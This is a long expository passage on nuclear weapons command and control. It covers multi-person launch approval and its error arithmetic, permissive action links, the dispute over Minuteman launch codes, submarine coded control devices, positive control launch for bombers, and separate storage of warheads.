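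The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why the Air Force needed a rule for this. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that officers at Malmstrom in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles onto alert during the crisis. The design required votes from two launch centres, but only one was ready, so the officers improvised a way round the requirement. One of them later said that he could have launched a missile on his own.

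### The arithmetic of joint approval

The benefit of having several approvers depends on how many there are and how many must agree. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each approver wrongly approves an unordered launch with probability 0.01, wrongly fails to act on a genuine order with probability 0.05, and takes an average time m to respond. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

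| Rule | Wrong launch | Wrong failure to launch | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.05 | m |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 | 1.5m |
| One of two | 0.0199 | 0.0025 | 0.5m |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0073 | 0.83m |
| Two of five | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.45m |

When a launch requires two of three approvals, a wrong launch happens if exactly two approvals are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or if all three are wrong, with probability 0.01³. The total is 0.000298. The system wrongly fails to launch if at least two of the three fail to approve, and the same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.00725.

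Requiring two approvers to agree makes wrong launches a hundred times rarer than with a single approver, but nearly doubles failures to launch. Letting either approver act alone has the opposite effects. Requiring two of three approvers reduces both kinds of error compared with a single approver, because one person can neither launch alone nor prevent a launch by being absent.

The spare person also saves time. If response times follow an exponential distribution, like the times to resolve an alarm in the earlier model, and have mean m, the first answer from three people takes m/3 on average. The second takes another m/2, for a total of 0.83m. With only two people, both of whom must answer, the average wait is m/2 for the first answer and another m for the second, or 1.5m in total. Real crews also have a checklist that takes some minimum time to complete, so extra approvers shorten only the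 variable part of the wait.

Economists have studied the same choice in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of choosing investment projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two successive managers approve it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either of two independent managers approves it. If each manager approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones. Which system does better depends on how many projects are bad and how much each kind of mistake costs.

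By the same reasoning, the best rule in the table depends on two ratios multiplied together. The first is how many chances crews have to launch wrongly for each genuine order, and the second is how many times worse a wrong launch is than a failure to retaliate. If the product is between about 0.24 and 456, two of three has the least expected harm of the three rules for two or three approvers. Above 456, two of two is better. If crews had a thousand chances to launch wrongly for every genuine order and both errors were equally bad, the product would be 1,000, which favours two of two. In peacetime the first ratio is plausibly at least that high, since crews have sat beside these controls for decades without receiving a genuine order. In a war it would fall steeply, and the case for a spare approver would grow.

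Minuteman combines two of these rules by requiring both officers in a crew, and two of a squadron's five crews, to act. If every officer has the error rates above, a crew acts wrongly once in 10,000 occasions and fails to act on almost 10 per cent of genuine orders. Requiring two of five crews cuts wrong launches to about one in 10 million and failures to about 0.04 per cent. But if an attack has destroyed three of the centres, both remaining crews have to act and the failure rate rises to nearly 19 per cent, which is the kind of case the timer and the aircraft are there to cover.

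### When the mistakes are shared

All these results assume that approvers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each approver's wrong approvals come from a cause that affects everyone at once. Each person still approves wrongly on one occasion in 100, but on one occasion in 500 they all do so together. The wrong-launch rate then rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0022 for two of three, and from 0.0001 to about 0.0021 for two of two, making the two rates almost the same.

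Adding approvers can't push the rate below 0.002, even if ten people must all agree. If the shared cause affects every officer in the squadron, the layered Minuteman figure rises from one in 10 million to roughly one in 500. Halving the shared errors therefore helps much more than adding another approver.

Failures to act can also share a cause, such as a nuclear attack. If a fifth of them do, the failure rate under a two-of-three rule doubles to about 1.5 per cent.

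The most worrying shared error is an unintended order that passes every check. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not say when this happened or how far the message travelled. If such a message carried valid codes, every crew that received it would follow its instructions correctly and approve the order for the same reason.

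Selection and training also make crews alike. Wiese explains that the reliability programme removes people who seem more likely to launch without an order and people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The remaining crews have attended the same courses and learned the same checklists. This reduces individual errors, but crews may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

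### Sagan's case against redundancy

Engineers call spare parts and duplicate checks redundancy. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding redundancy can make an organisation less safe. He was writing about guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, but the three mechanisms he described all apply to people who approve launches.

First, an added safeguard can create a common cause of failure or introduce a new danger. Every extra guard is another potential insider. Sagan's example is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, whom two of her bodyguards shot in 1984. *The Limits of Safety* also describes a nuclear case. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs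 aboard. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, warning officers might have mistaken the accident for the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

The second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care when they think somebody else is checking. Scott Snook, a former army officer, analysed a deadly case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot identified them as Iraqi. He asked his wingman to confirm, took an ambiguous reply as agreement and opened fire. The helicopters were American, and all 26 people aboard died.

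Sagan's third mechanism is overconfidence, which leads an organisation to use up its safety margin by taking more risk. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters. Managers had tolerated damage to the joint's main seal partly because a second seal sat behind it. The equivalent in a nuclear force would be keeping more missiles on high alert because so many people have to agree to a launch.

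Other scholars of organisations view redundancy much more favourably. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that it can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found support for this on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Several people watch every landing, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flying if they see something wrong. The carriers had few serious accidents, but their crews could also practise constantly and learn from small errors. Missile crews can rehearse a launch but have never had a real one to learn from.

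Sagan's point about insiders is strongest where each added person can do harm alone. An extra guard with a loaded gun can do so, but an extra missile crew cannot as long as the other centres are watching. Under joint approval, two insiders would have to conspire, and Gandhi's murder shows that this does happen. Adding crews creates more possible conspiracies, since two crews form only one pair but five form ten.

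Shirking would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a second person. Suppose one careful officer misses a false order once in 100 times. If two officers check independently, each would have to miss one in ten before the pair did no better than that single officer. Requiring both to authenticate a message makes such carelessness less likely, because neither can simply accept the other's work without breaking the procedure. Overconfidence is harder to dismiss than shirking, since the officials who decide how many missiles to keep on alert are far from the launch centre and its checks.

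### What crews do in tests

Trainees practise in a simulator that reproduces the launch centre. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) reports that they went through 25 to 30 sessions at Vandenberg in California, with tasks ranging from reporting a fault to launching a whole squadron. They continue training every month after joining a unit. Blair writes that a typical officer conducted hundreds of mock launches over several years.

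Strategic Command also requires the armed services to measure how reliably crews act. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines the instruction that sets out the method, a document his institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary, within the time limit, to commit a weapon. The measurement runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released. Some flight tests begin with a practice order. In other tests, held twice a year, Minuteman crews go through the whole procedure, including the key turn, but stop just short of firing.

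The results are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the 5 per cent failure rate in the table is too high or too low. Hayes criticises Strategic Command for leaving out the crews' reliability when it calculates the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In his made-up example, a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that acts correctly 85 per cent of the time together succeed 76.5 per cent of the time. He also cites Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, for the view that peacetime tests give little evidence of how the command system would behave under attack.

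The metric Hayes describes covers only "always", meaning whether crews carry out valid orders, and leaves out how often they would act on invalid ones. Simulators can present crews with false messages, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that a crew acts wrongly less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 trials without an error. Even then, the officers would know they were in a simulator and might act differently on real duty.

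In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on a monthly proficiency exam. Soon 92 officers were under suspicion, about half the launch officers at the base. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders had treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion, so officers who could have passed without cheating shared answers to get them. Cheating on an exam is very different from launching a missile without an order, but the case shows that misconduct can spread through crews, although the arithmetic depends on their errors being independent. It also shows that the scores gave a false picture of what the officers knew.

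### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to become a missile launch officer. He asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum reports in *How the End Begins* (2011) that the Air Force took Hering off the course. Officials held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his career ended.

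The Air Force had a serious reason to want crews who would not judge the order for themselves. Officers underground know almost nothing about why a president has ordered a launch. If each had a 30 per cent chance of refusing for reasons of conscience, a two-person crew would fail to carry out a genuine order about half the time, and an enemy who knew this might doubt that retaliation would come. Blair recalls that at the end of training he and his classmates signed statements that they were willing to fire without reservation. But Hering wanted to know what safeguard existed higher up, not to have a veto himself, and his instructors had none to describe.

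The crews' checks establish even less than Hering assumed. They show that a message carries valid codes, which the military holds and the president does not. Blair writes that launch officers like him could not tell whether the president had approved an order or it came from an unauthorised source. He was on alert in October 1973 when his crew received a real message to prepare its missiles for firing. The crew did not know that senior officials had raised the alert level while President Nixon slept.

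According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, practically every nuclear-armed state gives one head of state the authority to order nuclear use. Adding crews or keys would not have resolved Hering's concern, because every crew would have received the same valid order from the same person.

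## Locks that open only with the launch order

A rule that several officers must agree protects a weapon only while the officers follow it. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, depends less on good behaviour because the weapon's guards normally do not have the code. The United States first ordered PALs for its weapons in Europe, where American officials worried about their allies as well as their own troops.

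### Weapons in allied hands

Iklé (1958) had proposed the locks in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, and the case for them grew stronger as the United States spread its weapons among its NATO allies. Some allied fighter-bombers carried American bombs, and members of the congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of them. National Security Archive documents that appear in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* show a second worry. Two papers on the subject gave an official named Pender the feeling that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president.

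President Kennedy shared both concerns. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis deepened, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in NATO. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of PALs, adds a military reason for the locks. He explains that the Pentagon wanted nuclear shells and mines close to the West German border, and that locks addressed the danger that invading troops might capture them there early in a war or that a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission.

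In June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims in an attached paper, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
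3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces at times of high tension or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least in part, and that the locks would probably meet it fully. He expected the locks to deter the unauthorised use described in the third aim. Meeting the fourth would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He costed five programmes, the smallest covering only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cost about $23 million and which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. In March 1963 the US National Security Council put the programme in the top category of government work (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*,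 1963).

Bellovin writes that PALs had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He is right that Kennedy's order did not cover missiles in American silos, but Wiesner's third aim plainly included American troops in Europe. In the slides for his talk *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Bellovin also lists rogue or pressured American troops among the threats, though he calls control over allies the original motivation.

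### What the lock adds to a launch

Most early locks blocked part of the arming process until someone entered a preset number. On certain bombs that could not easily take this equipment, a combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug. Later designs also disable the weapon after too many wrong entries.

The limit on wrong entries matters more than the length of the code. A six-digit code has a million combinations. A thief who tried one every five seconds would find the right one in 29 days on average and 58 at most. But if ten wrong entries disable the weapon, the thief's chance of guessing the code is one in 100,000. The lock must also be hard to bypass, and Bellovin explains that a PAL sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier.

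The lock adds little delay because the code arrives in the launch order, which the crew has to wait for anyway. The war room does not need to make a second call, and nobody has to find another official. The crew enters the code as one more step in a checklist that takes a minute or two on a land-based missile.

If communications fail, the crew cannot fire. This reduces the chance of retaliation only if the government wanted crews that had lost contact to retaliate on their own judgement. Suppose an order has a 90 per cent chance of getting through after an attack. A disciplined crew would fire in 90 per cent of cases with or without a lock, because the order and the code travel together. In the other 10 per cent, the crew would not have permission to fire, so the lock would make no difference unless the government wanted it to fire without an order. In that case, the lock could prevent retaliation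 in the whole 10 per cent.

Adding a code makes the message longer and more likely to be corrupted. If noise ruins the original message 1 per cent of the time and the added code equally often, about 2 per cent of the longer messages arrive unusable. If three copies are sent and fail independently, all three fail about eight times in a million, so repetition easily overcomes noise. Repetition helps much less against jamming or the loss of a transmitter, which can stop every copy at once.

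### Locks on warheads and locks on launchers

Bellovin distinguishes a permissive action link (PAL), which is part of the weapon, from a use control system, which governs the launcher. A PAL would still protect a warhead that someone had removed from its missile, but a control on the launcher would not.

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians unlock the PALs of land-based and submarine missiles before they mount the warheads. A missile on alert therefore needs another barrier to unauthorised launch, which is that its crew lacks the codes needed to fire it.

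Controlling the launcher matters even if the warhead stays locked, because an enemy who saw the missile rise could not tell that the warhead was locked. Designers faced this problem with the Pershing II, an American missile deployed in Europe in the 1980s. Its computerised launch exercises ran a countdown that stopped one second before takeoff. William Stevens, a safety official at Sandia, feared that someone might deliberately launch a missile and formally dissented from the Army's plan. According to the National Security Archive, an Army captain solved the problem by fitting the missile's first stage with a device that needed a coded signal.

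### The forces' objections

Officers had practical reasons to resist the locks, which might break or leave a unit waiting for a code. Wiesner answered the first objection by pointing out that the device was simple. He believed people now generally agreed that it would not make the weapons less reliable. He treated the second as a problem of communication and management. A code could go wherever an order to fire could go, and a government that could not send such an order had no real control over the weapons anyway.

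Wiesner also offered the forces a way to relax this control in an emergency. Any level of command could hold the code, and the government could release it to the American officers who guarded the weapons. This would restore the units' existing readiness. The lock would still stop a thief who did not know the code, but much of the protection would be lost at times of high tension, when Wiesner's third aim mattered most, because the officers who had received the code could open the lock themselves.

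Some of the resistance was political. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, describes senior generals who thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and who took his order as a sign of distrust. According to the post, they misread him, and his concern was host countries and enemy capture. That is only partly fair to the generals, because Wiesner's paper named American forces among those the locks should restrain.

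Locks also benefited the Pentagon by making it safer to station weapons near the front. Kennedy had held weapons back because they lacked better controls, and the plan for locks made it easier to send them. The locks could make each weapon safer while increasing the number in exposed places, which resembles the overconfidence that Sagan described.

### The dispute over eight zeros

The US Department of Defense considered locks for Minuteman missiles in the United States separately from Kennedy's order for Europe. In August 1963, in *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), it put off a decision on them until it had a feasibility report. Popular accounts, such as one by Commonplace Facts (2020), conflate Kennedy's order with the later story about Minuteman codes.

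That story comes from Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had told Blair that he personally saw to the installation of locks on the Minuteman force. Blair replied that Strategic Air Command had set them all to zero so that they could not delay a wartime launch. The crews' checklist told them to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

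When the House Armed Services Committee later asked about the claim, the Air Force answered that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded with Air Force documents. The technical manual in force in June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code dials in the launch centre. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch, which unlocked the missiles, but none for entering a code first. The March 1978 manual includes that step. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a programme called Rivet Save, under which the command planned to remove the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and install panels that would work only with a code from the launch order.

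These documents strongly support Blair's main point, that before 1977 crews could unlock their missiles without receiving a code from outside. His own experience supports it too, although he served only from 1972 to 1974. The documents are weaker evidence that the code was eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel. The equipment may therefore have stored a different code, and the zeros may have been only a neutral setting for the dials. If so, the Air Force's denial would be literally true, but the crews would still have had everything they needed to unlock the missiles.

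The Air Force's reply is also misleading about timing, if Blair describes it correctly. He says the Air Force told Congress that crews needed a transmitted code during the 1970s, without mentioning that this requirement began only in 1977. Blair's original account was imprecise too. Bellovin objects that it called the Minuteman control a PAL when it was a control on the launcher. Bellovin still found the zeros unsurprising, because the Pentagon worried so much that a faulty lock or procedure could prevent a launch.

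The two-person rule was still an obstacle to a lone officer, but there was no lock to stop an intruder who captured the equipment or officers who conspired. Blair pressed the Air Force about this after he left, and in 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on terrorist threats.

The official history instead attributes the change to the decision to let one officer sleep during a shift. The new lock therefore compensated for a weaker two-person rule, although it also protected against a captured launch centre better than the old arrangement had.

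### Submarines and the captain's key

The US Navy avoided code controls for much longer. On surface ships, a commander could hold back a removable part of a weapon until it was time to fire. Stevens wrote that such a procedure was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would make them less ready.

The Navy also argued that submarines did not need a lock. Mel Lyman, a retired captain writing for the Naval Submarine League, explains that the force considered a PAL redundant because a submarine launch is so complex and involves so many people. A lock that depends on an outside message also threatens the readiness of a submerged submarine more than that of a silo linked by cable. However, a defender of the force, in another article for the League, called it a myth that the submarines' communications were few and fragile, and better communications would weaken the case against a code.

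A safety review of the Polaris A-3, an earlier submarine missile, found that one knowledgeable crew member could cause a missile to fly by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. The government made the Navy spend millions of dollars on changes to equipment and procedures. Requiring many people for the normal launch procedure does not protect against someone who can bypass it, and neither does a code that controls only that procedure.

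The Navy's position changed after the Cold War. In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, recommended locking an essential part of the launch system in a safe aboard each submarine. The crew would receive the combination only with the order to fire. President Clinton later required this, and the system, called the Trident Coded Control Device, entered full service on 1 October 1997.

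The crew cannot launch without the captain's key, which is kept in the safe. The safe has two locks with the same combination, either of which opens it, so a single broken lock cannot prevent a launch. The team on shore that sets the combination works in two groups, each of which knows only half of the combination. When a launch order arrives, the crew works out the combination from a value in the message.

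The designers were told not to delay a launch or lengthen the launch order. They avoided delay by having the crew open the safe during other preparations, so the extra approval runs in parallel with them. An extra approval in the president's decision would also have to run in parallel with other steps. Lyman reports that the system worked as designed in exercises and test launches during its first year.

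He insists that this is a use control and not a PAL, because it locks one part of the launch system rather than each weapon. He also says that the commission rejected the idea of a rogue submarine crew as fallacious. In his account, the combination gave captains a second, independent sign that an order was genuine, and the end of the Cold War made it acceptable for the submarines to be slightly less ready. A crew that obeys the system now needs the combination from outside the submarine before it can fire. There is no public information on how well the safe would withstand a whole crew with tools and several weeks at sea.

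### Britain's reliance on its officers

British officials considered permissive action links (PALs) in the 1960s. A BBC investigation, reproduced in HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, quotes advice that the government would need "ironclad" control over its weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the navy nor the air force fitted PALs. Until 1998, the air force kept bombs that could be armed with just a key like one for a bicycle lock.

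The navy treated the proposal as an insult and did not address the actual problem. A control that covers everyone need not imply that any particular officer is disloyal, and it also guards against impostors and intruders. Britain's more serious reason to hesitate was that it is a small country with few places from which to send a code, and an attack could destroy them all. The prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government is gone, and these would be useless if the missiles still needed a code from London.

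The World Socialist Web Site (2007), drawing on the BBC, reported that this left Britain as the only nuclear power without a technical barrier to a rogue launch, but the article compares Britain only with the United States, Russia and France, too few countries to support that claim. Official information is scarce. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new Trident submarines would have coded controls, the government declined to give details and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent", according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995). A former insider, writing in the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications*, recalls that every aspect of the current arrangements was secret until 2008.

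The American control did not automatically extend to British submarines. Lyman notes that the US Navy designed it for American use alone and could not let it affect equipment the two countries shared. Britain could therefore buy the same missiles and keep its own procedures. A British crew still has to authenticate an order, and several people have to take part in a launch. The essential difference from the American system is that the crew members collectively already have everything they need to fire.

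### Who holds the codes

A lock moves the power to complete a launch from the people beside the weapon to the people who hold the code. Blair writes that in the United States, the code holders are the staff of the Pentagon war room and of alternate command centres such as Strategic Command. Only the procedures and safeguards inside those centres stop them from sending a valid order that the president has not given.

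Keeping the codes in several places makes it more likely that at least one copy survives an attack. If each of four centres has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. But a false order could then come from any of the four. The always/never dilemma returns at a higher level of command, though it now involves fewer people, and they are easier to watch. The lock does not restrain a president, because a reckless order carries the same codes as a justified one.

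The lock also stops protecting a weapon once its code has gone out. In a limited strike, Blair, Philippe and Weiner write, crews would ordinarily receive a code that unlocks only particular missiles for particular targets. But a president who feared losing contact might also release codes for later strikes, or a universal code that unlocks every missile. Blair and colleagues warn that the military could then order further strikes without the president, and that a submarine crew cut off from command could fire on its own.

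No country has fought a limited nuclear war, so nobody knows whether a president would release the universal code. To undo a release, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and couriers would have to take them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day, and some submarines might need days or weeks just to return to port.

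## Forces that get ready without being committed

A code is hard to take back once the crews have it, so the safest preparations are those a force can make before anyone sends one. In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers became able to take off with hydrogen bombs and fly towards the Soviet Union before the president had decided to go to war. They flew to a set point on their route and turned back unless they received an explicit order to go on. The Air Force first called this procedure "fail-safe" and later "positive control launch". Despite the later name, the rule that bombers turn back without an order is a form of negative control, because it prevents an attack that nobody has ordered.

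### Splitting the decision in two

The procedure appears in RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could leave SAC unable to mount a sizable reply. SAC's first reactions depended on air defence alerts. Because these alerts also disrupted civilian life, commanders could declare them only on clear evidence, which RAND thought was unlikely to arrive before the bombs fell.

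RAND proposed separating the decision to prepare from the decision to attack. SAC would assemble crews, ready aircraft and even take off on ambiguous evidence, accepting that some alarms would be false. The more demanding the response, the stronger the evidence it would need. RAND warned that without a fail-safe rule, an order to take off "comes close to being a final decision".

The Air Force then tested whether it could reach bombers in flight. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the chief of staff reports that the "go" message reached 95 per cent of the aircraft tested. He also tells the other service chiefs that on 1 March 1958 he instructed SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency.

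Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, writes that President Eisenhower approved the system that year. He says the bombers circled near the Arctic until they received an order to attack or return. The chief of staff's memorandum describes a safer rule, under which crews went home if they heard nothing. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gives the same rule and adds that a crew ordered to proceed still had to check the order with its base.

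The default of turning back without an order matters because radio messages get lost. Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and that any message has an independent 95 per cent chance of reaching each aircraft. If crews fly on unless recalled, five on average will miss the recall and continue to their targets. The chance that all 100 turn back is about 0.6 per cent. If crews turn back unless ordered on, none will attack because of a lost message. In a real war, about five bombers would miss the order to attack and turn back.

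Putting part of the force in the air carried risks even if the alarm proved false. Headquarters could send a "go" message by mistake, an aircraft could crash, or the enemy could react to the take-off. The chief of staff's claim that this was done "without the slightest risk" was therefore too strong.

### Hours in place of minutes

Positive control launch let bombers escape an attack without using up the president's time to think. According to Burr, the missile-warning radars the United States was building in 1960 would give at best 15 minutes' notice. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that SAC put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert. Because those bombers needed 15 minutes to leave the ground, they could not wait for leaders to discuss the warning.

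Once the bombers were airborne, the deadline moved to the turning point. If that point was four hours into a flight of eight hours or more, the president had four hours to find out whether the attack was real. Time magazine considered it overwhelmingly likely that SAC would recall the aircraft long before they reached the turning point.

Launching bombers to gain time leaves them vulnerable when they return. They come back together, short of fuel and with tired crews, and a second attack could catch them on the ground. Launching on every doubtful signal would also wear out the force. SAC used the earlier steps more readily than the later ones. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, bomber crews went to their aircraft, but the bombers did not take off.

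### Armed bombers in the air every day

SAC also kept some bombers in the air at all times, a practice known as airborne alert. These aircraft could survive an attack that came without warning. Andrew Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that the practice lasted from 1958 through the 1960s and ended because of a series of accidents.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell on farmland. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe.

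On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, on the coast of Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four nuclear bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover the fourth from the sea.

Brown's list of accidents stops at Palomares, so it omits the bomber crash near Thule in January 1968. The explosives in the bombs detonated and contaminated the ice with plutonium. The crash led SAC to stop flying armed bombers on airborne alert almost immediately.

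None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. They are a stronger argument against continuous flying than against launching on warning, because continuous flying involves far more flights. If one armed flight in 10,000 ended in a crash, twelve flights a day would produce a crash about every 27 months. A force of 100 bombers that took off on one false alarm a year would have a crash about once a century.

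### How the flights looked from Moscow

In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American bomber flights towards the Soviet frontier. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958) records the Soviet arguments that Moscow might mistake the flights for a real attack and that American generals might fail to recall the aircraft in time.

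Moscow aimed much of this at foreign audiences. Only 15 of the 249 commentaries it broadcast in the two weeks after the protest went to Soviet listeners. At the UN Security Council, the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, replied that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks" (*Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting*, 1958).

But Eisenhower had privately raised the same danger a month before Gromyko did. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes his reaction to a Soviet complaint that an American aircraft had entered Soviet airspace in the Far East. His military advisers had pressed him to retaliate if Soviet aircraft seemed to be moving towards the United States. He thought Soviet leaders might reason the same way and mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

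The cases differ because positive control launch did not require bombers to enter Soviet airspace, but in both, an observer can see aircraft approaching and cannot see the order that will make them turn back. Publicity about the procedure helped provoke the protest, though it could have reassured Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records the president's distress that the Pentagon had approved the press releases.

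Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) presented the U.S. proposal for international inspection in the Arctic as a way to allay fears of surprise attack. The Soviet Union vetoed the proposal, and the Security Council rejected a Soviet resolution against the bomber flights by nine votes to one. The bombers still had a set point at which to turn back, but the two governments had no agreed way to show each other that a launch was only a precaution.

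### Why a missile cannot wait in the air

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts towards its target. Its launch crew cannot recall it or make it circle while leaders think. RAND therefore classed firing an intercontinental missile as a final decision, with "the cost of World War III". The Air Force chief of staff used the same fact to argue for bombers, since nobody would want to fire missiles on a warning that might be false.

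In 1960 planners at the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based only on a warning system. Burr notes that they preferred to rely on sensors that would detect nuclear explosions. This would have removed the risk of launching because of a false radar signal, but it would have meant absorbing the first hits.

Test missiles carry a device that can destroy them on command if they fly off course, and in 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting one to deployed missiles. The usual objection is that an enemy who learned the signal could destroy every missile in a strike.

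A self-destruct signal also has the wrong default, because the missile attacks if the signal fails to arrive. A rule closer to the bombers' would leave the warhead unarmed unless it received a "go" code in flight. But the enemy would then have up to half an hour to jam the code and, as with the Pershing II, might fire back without knowing that the warhead was harmless. For a missile, the pause therefore has to come before launch. Submarines can pause for a long time because they can stay hidden while waiting for orders.

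### Warheads kept in store

Storing warheads away from their missiles works like a turning point, but more slowly. The missile crew can train and move its launcher, but cannot carry out a nuclear attack until somebody delivers a warhead and technicians fit it. If no order arrives, the warhead stays in storage. If assembly takes several hours, a ten-minute false alarm cannot cause a nuclear launch.

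China relied on this separation for decades. Mark Stokes, a former US defence official, described in *China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System* (2010) how China kept most of its warheads in a central complex in the Qinling mountains and only small numbers near the missile bases. The arrangement suited a government that had promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and planned to retaliate only after an attack had ended.

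India went further and divided the weapons between organisations. Civilian scientists held the nuclear cores, while the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. Pakistan also kept its warheads apart in peacetime, but its army controls the programme and has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Arceneaux compared the two countries in 2015 and finds that military intervention in politics lets the armed forces set up more responsive procedures. Feaver's theory had predicted the opposite, that strong civilian control would make leaders more willing to hand weapons to the military. Arceneaux also finds that the threats each country faced do not explain the difference well.

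This causes a delay of hours or days, depending on how far the parts have to travel and how completely technicians have taken the weapon apart. Arceneaux writes in his 2023 study that Russia also keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That cannot be true of the intercontinental missiles Russia has on alert, but it may be true of its shorter-range weapons.

American reformers have proposed similar delays for their own missiles. Brown lists options including pinning open a safety switch in each Minuteman silo, piling several metres of earth on the silo doors, and storing the warheads elsewhere. The Obama administration rejected reductions in alert rates in its 2010 review of nuclear policy because an adversary might attack before the United States had restored its forces to readiness. In a crisis, both sides might also race to reassemble their weapons.

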